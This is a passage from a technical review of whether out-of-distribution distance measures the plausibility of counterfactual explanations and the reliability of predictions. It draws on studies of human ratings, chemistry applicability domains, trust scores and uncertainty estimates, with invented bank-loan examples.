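| CEM | 0.59 | 43% | 0.04 |
| VLK | 0.66 | 49% | 0.08 |
| Revise | 0.33 | 46% | 0.32 |

Min-Edit looks for the smallest change that alters the class. CEM and VLK also penalise images that an autoencoder reconstructs badly, and Revise searches inside a generative model. The local outlier score, a version of the local outlier factor, is the measure most closely related to out-of-distribution distance. Revise's images score far better on it than the human images do, although the network was least certain about Revise's images. The human images score nearly the same as Min-Edit's images, which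 people would hardly recognise as the intended digit. Delaney and colleagues calculated the score from pixels, so a barely altered digit can still score as normal.

The human scores need some caution because Delaney and colleagues averaged all participants' versions of each digit before scoring it, and the average may be smoother than anything a person drew. The instructions also matter, since someone asked to help a program recognise a 5 will naturally draw a clear 5. That doesn't establish that a clear 5 best explains why the network classified the image as a 3, and nobody in the study judged the finished images as explanations. The drawings do suggest that people think of a counterfactual as a recognisable member of the other class. This supports requiring counterfactuals to be plausible, but not using the local outlier score to measure plausibility.

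### Do people's ratings follow the distance?

Delaney and colleagues summarise a series of studies by Förster and colleagues in which participants rated one method's counterfactuals as more typical, realistic and suitable than those of a method following Wachter and colleagues. People can apparently notice when a counterfactual is unrealistic, at least when asked about it.

Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, analysed ratings of 30 counterfactuals by 206 people, 10 of whom they excluded. The best predictors of satisfaction were feasibility, meaning whether someone could carry out the suggested changes, and trust that the changes would work. This supports the argument that impossible advice makes a bad explanation. But the same people rated both satisfaction and the other qualities, so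 someone who liked an explanation may have rated it higher on all of them.

A low out-of-distribution distance also doesn't make a change feasible. A bank might tell a 60-year-old that it would have approved his loan if he were 35. The training data may include many 35-year-olds with his income, so the counterfactual would then have a very low distance, but he can't become 35. Feasibility depends on the applicant's starting point, which isn't part of the distance between the example and the data.

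Liedeker and colleagues directly compared people's ratings of counterfactuals with a distance score. They generated 85 counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease, and scored each by its average distance to its five nearest neighbours. Each of 167 participants rated 12 counterfactuals for accuracy, understandability, plausibility, detail and satisfaction, and the researchers combined the five ratings into one score. The correlation between this combined score and distance was below 0.1 in absolute value. Of the seven measures tested, only the trust score, which compares distances to different classes, correlated significantly with the combined score across all 85 counterfactuals, at 0.31. Models that combined several measures also predicted the ratings poorly.

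The results for single datasets are harder to interpret. For mushrooms, distance and several other measures correlated negatively with the combined score, which Liedeker and colleagues read as a preference for fewer and smaller changes. However, participants answered on a scale from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", and the researchers don't mention reversing it. The average rating for understandability was 1.87, which would be surprisingly bad if 4 meant yes. If the correlations use the original scale, people preferred mushrooms farther from the data. For heart disease, none of the measures correlated significantly with the ratings.

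These findings make it unlikely that distance is a good substitute for asking people, but a modest connection is still possible. With 85 examples, a measured correlation of 0.1 is compatible with a true one of about 0.3. Pooling the datasets could also hide a connection, because distances among mushrooms with 22 features aren't comparable with distances among heart patients with 13. And all 85 counterfactuals came from a method that steers towards prototypes of the target class, so there may have been few absurd ones. If distance mainly helps to catch absurd examples, the study could have missed that benefit.

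## Does the distance show where the model is reliable?

People often take a large out-of-distribution distance as a warning that the model's prediction may be wrong. The commonest mistake is to apply this warning to the wrong case. The score belongs to the explanatory example, while the prediction that someone wants to rely on belongs to the query. Two of the eight loan applications from the earlier example show the difference, with each serving as the other's retrieved counterfactual:

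| Query | Query's distance to its nearest other case | Counterfactual | Counterfactual's distance to its nearest other case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | R4 | 2 |
| R4 | 2 | A1 | 1 |

A loan officer who relied on the counterfactual's score would trust the prediction for R4 more than the one for A1, even though R4 has less support in the data.

Averaging the distance scores of many explanatory examples doesn't show how reliable the model is. A test set gives a fair estimate of accuracy because its cases are drawn in the same way as future ones, whereas a selection rule picks explanatory examples for being typical, unusual or close to another class. Among the public datasets in the random-forest study by Yampolsky and colleagues, for example, MNIST had the most distant counterfactuals, yet the forest was most accurate on it.

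It makes more sense to measure the distance from the query to the training data, and to ask whether that predicts errors.

### Data uncertainty and model uncertainty

A prediction can be uncertain because the outcome itself varies, which is called data (or aleatoric) uncertainty. If the bank has approved half of the applicants with a certain score and loan amount and refused the other half, no classifier can do better than guess for the next such applicant. Model (or epistemic) uncertainty arises when several models fit the training data but give different predictions for the case. More records of the same kind reduce model uncertainty but not data uncertainty.

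*Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* describes a common way to separate them, which is to train several models and compare the probabilities they give:

total uncertainty = entropy of the average prediction

data uncertainty = average entropy of the separate predictions

model uncertainty = total uncertainty − data uncertainty

With two classes, entropy is 1 bit for a fifty-fifty prediction and 0 for a certain one. Suppose four models estimate the chance of approval for a borderline application and for a request for $5 million:

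| Application | Four estimates | Total | Data | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| $5 million | 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

The argument for using distance as a warning is that model uncertainty should grow as cases become sparser. The average estimate is 0.5 for both applications, but only the second has too little data.

How quickly models' predictions diverge with distance from the training data depends on the type of model. Suppose the bank uses a linear model in which the log-odds of approval are twice the number of credit steps above 4.5. An applicant with a score of 600 (6 steps) then has a 95% chance of approval, and one with a score of 850 (11 steps) has a 99.9998% chance, even though the highest score on file is 650. Other linear models that fit the same records would mostly give similar predictions. A more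 flexible model could predict a falling chance of approval above 650, so predictions from a set of such models would differ for the same applicant. The linear model's high confidence is probably justified here, since higher credit scores rarely hurt an applicant, but it comes from the assumption of linearity and not from any nearby record.

### The applicability domain in chemistry

Chemists have long used distance to judge where a model is reliable. They train models to predict, for example, whether a molecule is toxic before anyone makes it. The OECD's principles for validating these models require each model to have a defined applicability domain, the range of molecules for which its predictions are reliable enough to use. In *Efficiency of different measures for defining the applicability domain of classification models*, Klingspohn, Mathea and colleagues (2017) distinguish novelty detection,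 which uses only the molecule's features, from confidence estimation, which also uses the trained classifier. They expect a molecule's closeness to the decision boundary to predict errors even better than its distance from the training data.

*PGFS++* (2026), which presents a method for designing molecules, uses a typical distance rule. A molecule is inside the domain if its average distance to its 27 nearest training molecules is at most the training set's average plus 1.5 standard deviations. This cutoff keeps 94.1% of the training molecules. The rule doesn't use prediction errors, so someone still has to check whether predictions get worse beyond the cutoff.

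Distance from the training data often shows where a model is reliable. *ToxLens* (2026) divided test molecules into quarters by how similar each was to its nearest training molecule. In this table, perfect predictions give an AUROC and an MCC (the correlation between predicted and true classes) of 1, while guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and an MCC of 0. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy.

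| Test molecules | AUROC | MCC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least similar quarter | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Most similar quarter | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.08 |

The pattern varied between kinds of toxicity. AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.96 for one kind, but changed little for the Ames test, which detects mutations. *ToxLens* therefore warns against using similarity as a rule for single molecules.

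Better accuracy can also require excluding most molecules. In *Skin Doctor*, a set of models that predict skin allergies, one model's MCC rose from 0.41 to 0.59 when it was limited to molecules very similar to their five nearest training molecules, but only 28% of the test set met that cutoff. A looser cutoff excluded about 3% of the molecules and barely changed the overall result, but the MCC for the excluded ones was 0.2 or lower. The looser cutoff seems more useful, since it removes the worst predictions and keeps about 97% of the molecules.

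Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models*, tested the idea with four types of model on five datasets, mostly of material properties. They estimated the density of the training data and defined:

dissimilarity of x = 1 − (density at x) / (highest density at any training case)

Schultz and colleagues counted a prediction as reliable if its error was smaller than the typical error from always guessing the average. Dissimilarity identified reliable predictions better than their naive baseline did in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. When they grouped predictions by dissimilarity and judged each group by its average error, dissimilarity separated reliable from unreliable groups perfectly in 16 of the 20. Groups are easier to classify because a single error is partly luck. They also chose the cutoffs using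 the same groups, which makes the result look better than it is.

On simulated data, 93% of the predictions that passed the cutoff were reliable by the original standard, but only 19% were when the allowed error was cut to a hundredth of its original level. Distance can thus identify gross failures without separating good predictions from excellent ones. When the outcomes were shuffled so that the features no longer predicted anything, the model did worse than the naive guess in nearly every group, including those closest to the training data. A small distance therefore doesn't make predictions reliable if the model has learned nothing.

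Distant cases may also be harder for other reasons. A strange molecule might be difficult to predict even for a model trained on many like it. *QT-Net* (2026) compares errors on the same molecule between models trained on its kind and models that weren't, so the molecule's own difficulty cancels out. Separately, error rose with distance from the training set in every model configuration the paper tried.

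### The nearest neighbour is a weak guide

Unlike most of these studies, *Physics-Based Molecular Fingerprints from Spectral Graph Theory Provide Efficient Geometry-Aware Measures* (2026) uses the distance to the single nearest training case to rank test molecules by expected error. The benefit was modest and depended on how the researchers represented the molecules. When they kept only the molecules closest to the training data, their own representation reduced error more than the others did in five of seven tasks.

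Khurshid, Loganathan and Duvinage (2024), in *Comparative Evaluation of Applicability Domain Definition Methods for Regression Models*, compared several measures on five datasets, including house prices and wine quality. They sorted the test cases by each measure and accepted them in order until the average error reached a threshold. Coverage is the percentage of test cases accepted, averaged over seven regression models.

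| Measure | Average coverage | Range across datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement within an ensemble of models | 62% | 48–75% |
| Distance to the fifth-nearest training case | 46% | 30–72% |
| Average distance to the five nearest | 46% | 33–69% |
| Distance to the nearest | 25% | 9–34% |

The last row shows the basic out-of-distribution distance, measured at the query. It performs poorly, which fits the earlier point that one stray neighbour can make an isolated case look well supported. Using five neighbours nearly doubles the coverage, and on the Boston housing data both five-neighbour measures perform slightly better than the ensemble.

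The ensemble's advantage makes sense because its members respond to the features that matter for the prediction, while a distance counts every feature. Khurshid and colleagues also found that a warning works better when it comes from the model making the prediction. A Bayesian neural network, whose weights are probability distributions, reached 45% coverage on other models' predictions and 68% on its own.

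Distance is still useful when an algorithm searches for confident predictions. *PROFIS*, another method for designing molecules, maximises the classifier's confidence, so high confidence can't also be used to check whether a prediction is reliable. It therefore defines its domain by similarity to the three nearest training molecules. Counterfactual searches that aim for a confident prediction have the same problem.

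### Errors close to the data

Where classes overlap, predictions can be worst where the training data is densest. In the earlier example, two equally common classes have normal distributions centred at −0.5 and +0.5. With 1,000 training cases, a query at the boundary is typically 0.0014 from the nearest case, and even the best possible classifier gets it wrong half the time. A query at +3 is typically 0.054 away, or 38 times as far, but the best classifier gets it wrong only 5% of the time.

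Chemists use the term "activity cliff" for cases where very similar molecules have very different effects. *When Molecular Similarity Works* (2026) cites findings that models are least accurate at these cliffs, and notes that average test-set error can hide the problem.

Wrong labels also cause errors close to the data. Suppose the bank's classifier copies the outcome of the nearest application, and a clerk has mistakenly recorded A1 as refused. The classifier will then refuse a new applicant almost identical to A1, even though his distance from the training data is tiny. The closer an applicant is to A1, the more likely this error becomes.

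### Correct predictions far from the data

Some people define the safe region as the convex hull of the training data. With two features, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around all the points. Predicting inside it counts as interpolation, and predicting outside it counts as extrapolation. But Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun argued in 2021 that, with many features, almost every new case lies outside the hull.

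If a bank has 1,000 applications with 784 independent features, a new applicant's value for any one feature falls within the recorded range with probability 999/1001. All 784 values fall within their ranges with probability (999/1001)^784, or about 0.21. The other 79% of new applicants must lie outside the convex hull of the recorded applications, and so do many of the remaining 21%, because the hull fills only part of the space those ranges enclose. Real features are correlated, so the exact figure will differ.

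Models often classify cases outside the hull correctly. In *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018) used a network that classified 99.07% of new MNIST digits correctly. If nearly all of those digits lie outside the hull of the training images, being outside it is a poor sign of error. Being inside the hull doesn't guarantee a correct answer either, because the hull can include regions with no training data. As Schultz and colleagues note, the hull of points arranged in a circle includes the empty middle.

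A case can also be far away only in features that the model ignores. Suppose the bank's old applications come from branches numbered 1 to 10, and it opens a new branch numbered 900. Unscaled L2 distance puts the new branch's applicants hundreds of units from all the old ones, but a model that never uses the branch number treats them like any other applicant. Ignoring the branch number is harmless if the branch makes no difference, but it may cause the model to fail if the new branch mainly serves farmers, whose incomes follow a different pattern.

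### Do detectors ask the wrong question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make the broadest criticism of distance and uncertainty scores. They argue that the usual methods for detecting out-of-distribution inputs fail because they don't measure whether an input comes from a different distribution. Distance-based methods measure how far an input's features are from those of the training data, and uncertainty-based methods measure how unsure the model is about which of its known classes to choose.

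A classifier can be unsure about familiar images and very confident about foreign ones. ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, contains many pictures that show several things at once. A classifier is understandably unsure about these, even though they come from the same source as its training data. Across 14 models, uncertainty-based methods let through more than 60% of foreign images on average when the threshold was set to let through 95% of familiar ones.

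More training data doesn't remove the difficulty. With unlimited data, model uncertainty would shrink to zero, but foreign inputs would still exist. In an experiment with aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, a detector based on model uncertainty became worse as the training set grew. Nobody can weight the features in a distance-based detector correctly without knowing what the foreign inputs will look like. When this was known, keeping only the most revealing features improved detection with Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average.

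*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026), the one recent paper to respond directly to the argument, accepts it and adds to it. The paper found that a widely used benchmark had labeled a class from the training data as foreign. Correcting this raised a detector's AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. A score below 0.5 means the detector rated the "foreign" images as more familiar than the others, which is reasonable if the model had trained on them. Some reported failures therefore come from faulty tests, although this doesn't answer the main objection.

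The objection matters less to someone who only wants to know whether a prediction is right. In one test, Li, Lu and colleagues used a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. When they used its uncertainty to flag unfamiliar examples, they missed more than 95% of those from SNLI, another dataset for the same task. Detection failed, but the model may well answer many of those examples correctly, and flagging them all would then discard correct answers. Li, Lu and colleagues similarly argue that a hospital usually wants a model that works on another hospital's images, not one that rejects them. When they trained a network to be unsure about unfamiliar images, its accuracy on altered versions of familiar ones fell by more than 10%.

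### Detecting wrong predictions

Failure prediction is the more practical task of judging whether the model has classified a given case correctly. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, cite earlier findings that better detection of foreign inputs doesn't necessarily mean better detection of errors. They also trained two networks on the same photographs and found that one was better at recognising handwritten digits as foreign, but its confidence was a poorer guide to its mistakes on ordinary photographs.

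They recommend using two scores, one for foreignness and one for confidence, and accepting a prediction only if it passes both thresholds. The system should accept familiar inputs that the model classifies correctly and reject everything else. Their measure is based on:

precision = (correct familiar cases accepted) / (all cases accepted)

recall = (correct familiar cases accepted) / (all familiar cases)

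F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a bank receives 100 applications of the usual kind and 20 from a population that it has never served. These invented figures show what a distance limit might add:

| Rule | Usual, correct | Usual, wrong | Foreign | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 85 | 4 | 12 | 0.85 |
| With distance limit, foreign cases far away | 82 | 4 | 2 | 0.87 |
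| With distance limit, foreign cases nearby | 82 | 4 | 10 | 0.84 |

The limit rejects three good predictions each time, so it is worthwhile only if it also removes many foreign cases. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* likewise reports that adding a detection score helped considerably when the foreign images were very different from the training data, but only marginally when they were similar. The wrong predictions for usual applications stay in the table throughout because their distance does not distinguish them from correct predictions.

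### Trust scores

The trust score of Jiang and colleagues addresses some of these errors by comparing distances to different classes:

trust score of x = (distance to the nearest class other than the predicted one) / (distance to the predicted class)

A score above 1 means the predicted class is the closest, while a score below 1 means another class is closer, which suggests the prediction may be a mistake. Before measuring distances, the method removes a chosen share of the most isolated training cases from each class so that a stray record can't make a class seem close.

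The table gives the formula's results, without the removal step, for new applications at the bank with eight on file. The classifier again copies the outcome of the nearest application.

| New application | Prediction | Distance to approved | Distance to refused | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score 550, $10,000 | approved | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.00 |
| Score 520, $10,000 | refused | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.14 |
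| Score 600, $5 million | approved | 494 | 498 | 1.01 |

The last two applications get similar trust scores, although the applicant with a score of 520 is close to both classes and the request for $5 million is far from both. As a case moves away from all the data, its distances to the two classes become almost equal and their ratio approaches 1. Out-of-distribution distance distinguishes the two cases (1.4 and 494), so it works well alongside the trust score.

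Removing isolated cases can change the result a lot. If the method drops a quarter of each class, it removes R4 and A4. The nearest refused application to the applicant with a score of 520 is then R2, 3.4 steps away, and the trust score falls from 1.14 to 1.6/3.4, or 0.47. The prediction now looks like a mistake. Whether it is one depends on whether R4 was a fluke or the bank's normal practice, and the formula can't determine that.

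Jiang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions and with enough data, a classifier agrees with the best possible classifier when the trust score is high and disagrees with it when the score is low. They point out that a high score doesn't guarantee a correct prediction. Where the classes overlap, even the best possible classifier is often wrong, and the score can't detect those errors.

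In experiments on five datasets with a small or moderate number of features, the trust score identified correct and incorrect predictions better than the classifier's own confidence did. The advantage shrank as the classifier became more accurate. On three image datasets, the score offered little or no improvement, and on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the result was essentially negative. *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022) later combined the classifier's output with a case's similarity to its neighbours in every class.

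### Monte Carlo dropout and a test with clothes

Kenny and Keane measured certainty with Monte Carlo dropout, which estimates a network's uncertainty without using distances. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of the network's units at each step. Normally all the units are on when the network makes predictions, but Monte Carlo dropout keeps switching some off and takes the average and standard deviation of the predictions over many runs on the same input.

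Suppose four runs give an image probabilities of 0.95, 0.10, 0.80 and 0.35 of being an eight. The average is 0.55 and the standard deviation is 0.34, so the prediction depends heavily on which units are on. If all four runs gave 0.55, the average would be the same but the standard deviation would be 0, which would suggest an ambiguous image more than missing data. The method needs a network with dropout layers, and it can miss an error that all the thinned networks share.

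In 2021, Delaney, Greene and Keane compared this technique with trust scores in a test of a digit-reading network on pictures of digits and clothes. The network often gave absurd answers with about 99% confidence, such as labelling a shirt an eight, so its raw confidence was a poor warning of error.

Trust scores did better. They were significantly lower for the clothes as a group than for the digits, and they were also lower for the images that the local outlier factor flagged (a mean of 0.971) than for the rest (1.319). The average from Monte Carlo dropout, with 100 runs per image, correlated with the trust score at about 0.78, although the two methods work very differently.

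This is good evidence that trust scores detect very unfamiliar images, but weaker evidence that they show where the network is reliable. The network can only name digits, so it gets every image of clothes wrong, and detecting clothes here is the same as detecting errors. The researchers didn't report whether the digits with low trust scores were the ones the network got wrong.

In their second experiment, they scored counterfactuals for digits that the network had misclassified. They compared three methods. One retrieved the nearest unlike neighbour, another made small changes, following Wachter and colleagues, and the last, Proto-CF, used an autoencoder and class prototypes to guide the search.

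The retrieved images had an average certainty of about 0.93 under Monte Carlo dropout, compared with about 0.67 for the Proto-CF images, which were often blurry and had a mean trust score of 0.977. For one 5 that the network had taken for a 3, the retrieved image had a certainty of 0.99 and a trust score of 1.18, compared with 0.56 and 1.00 for the Proto-CF image. The Wachter-style method changed the misclassified digits so little that their trust scores stayed almost the same, and many of the resulting images were probably adversarial examples.

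Delaney, Greene and Keane conclude that the retrieved images are well grounded in the training data, though they differ more from the query. These scores all describe the counterfactuals. They can help a researcher choose which image to show, but they don't measure how likely the network was to misread the original digit.

### What to measure instead

A bank can directly measure where its classifier is reliable. It sets aside some applications with known outcomes, trains the classifier on the rest, and calculates the distance from each held-out application to the training data. It then groups the held-out applications into bands by distance and reports the error rate in each. Each band needs enough applications to give a precise error rate. With 100 applications in a band and an error rate of 8%, the standard error is about 2.7 percentage points, so the bank couldn't tell that band from one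 with an error rate of 12%.

Few held-out cases from the usual stream will be very far from the training data. To test distant cases, the bank could leave out a whole group, such as all the farmers, train on everyone else and measure the error on the farmers. Schultz and colleagues similarly hold out entire clusters of data. This test works only for groups the bank already has on file, and only if they differ from the rest.

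The bank should also check calibration in each band. If the classifier is 90% confident in 100 predictions, about 90 of them should be right. Confidence can become misleading with distance even where accuracy does not fall, and Schultz and colleagues found that uncertainty estimates usually got worse as cases became less similar to the training data. In *Explaining Low Perception Model Competency with High-Competency Counterfactuals*, Pohland and Tomlin (2025) calculate a score by multiplying a network's confidence by the estimated probability that the image is in distribution, so a confidence of 0.98 and a probability of 0.2 give about 0.2. They calibrate the score to match the network's accuracy on held-out images, but those images are all in distribution, so the match may not hold for out-of-distribution images.

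Finally, the bank should split each distance band using a class-relative measure such as the trust score. This separates queries deep inside a class from queries that have just as many neighbours but lie between classes. The split matters even more if the bank wants to estimate the classifier's reliability on a counterfactual. A search for the smallest change that alters the outcome stops just past the decision boundary, where errors are common. If 5% of the predictions in a distance band are wrong, most of those errors may involve applications near the boundary, and counterfactuals in that band could have an error rate several times higher.
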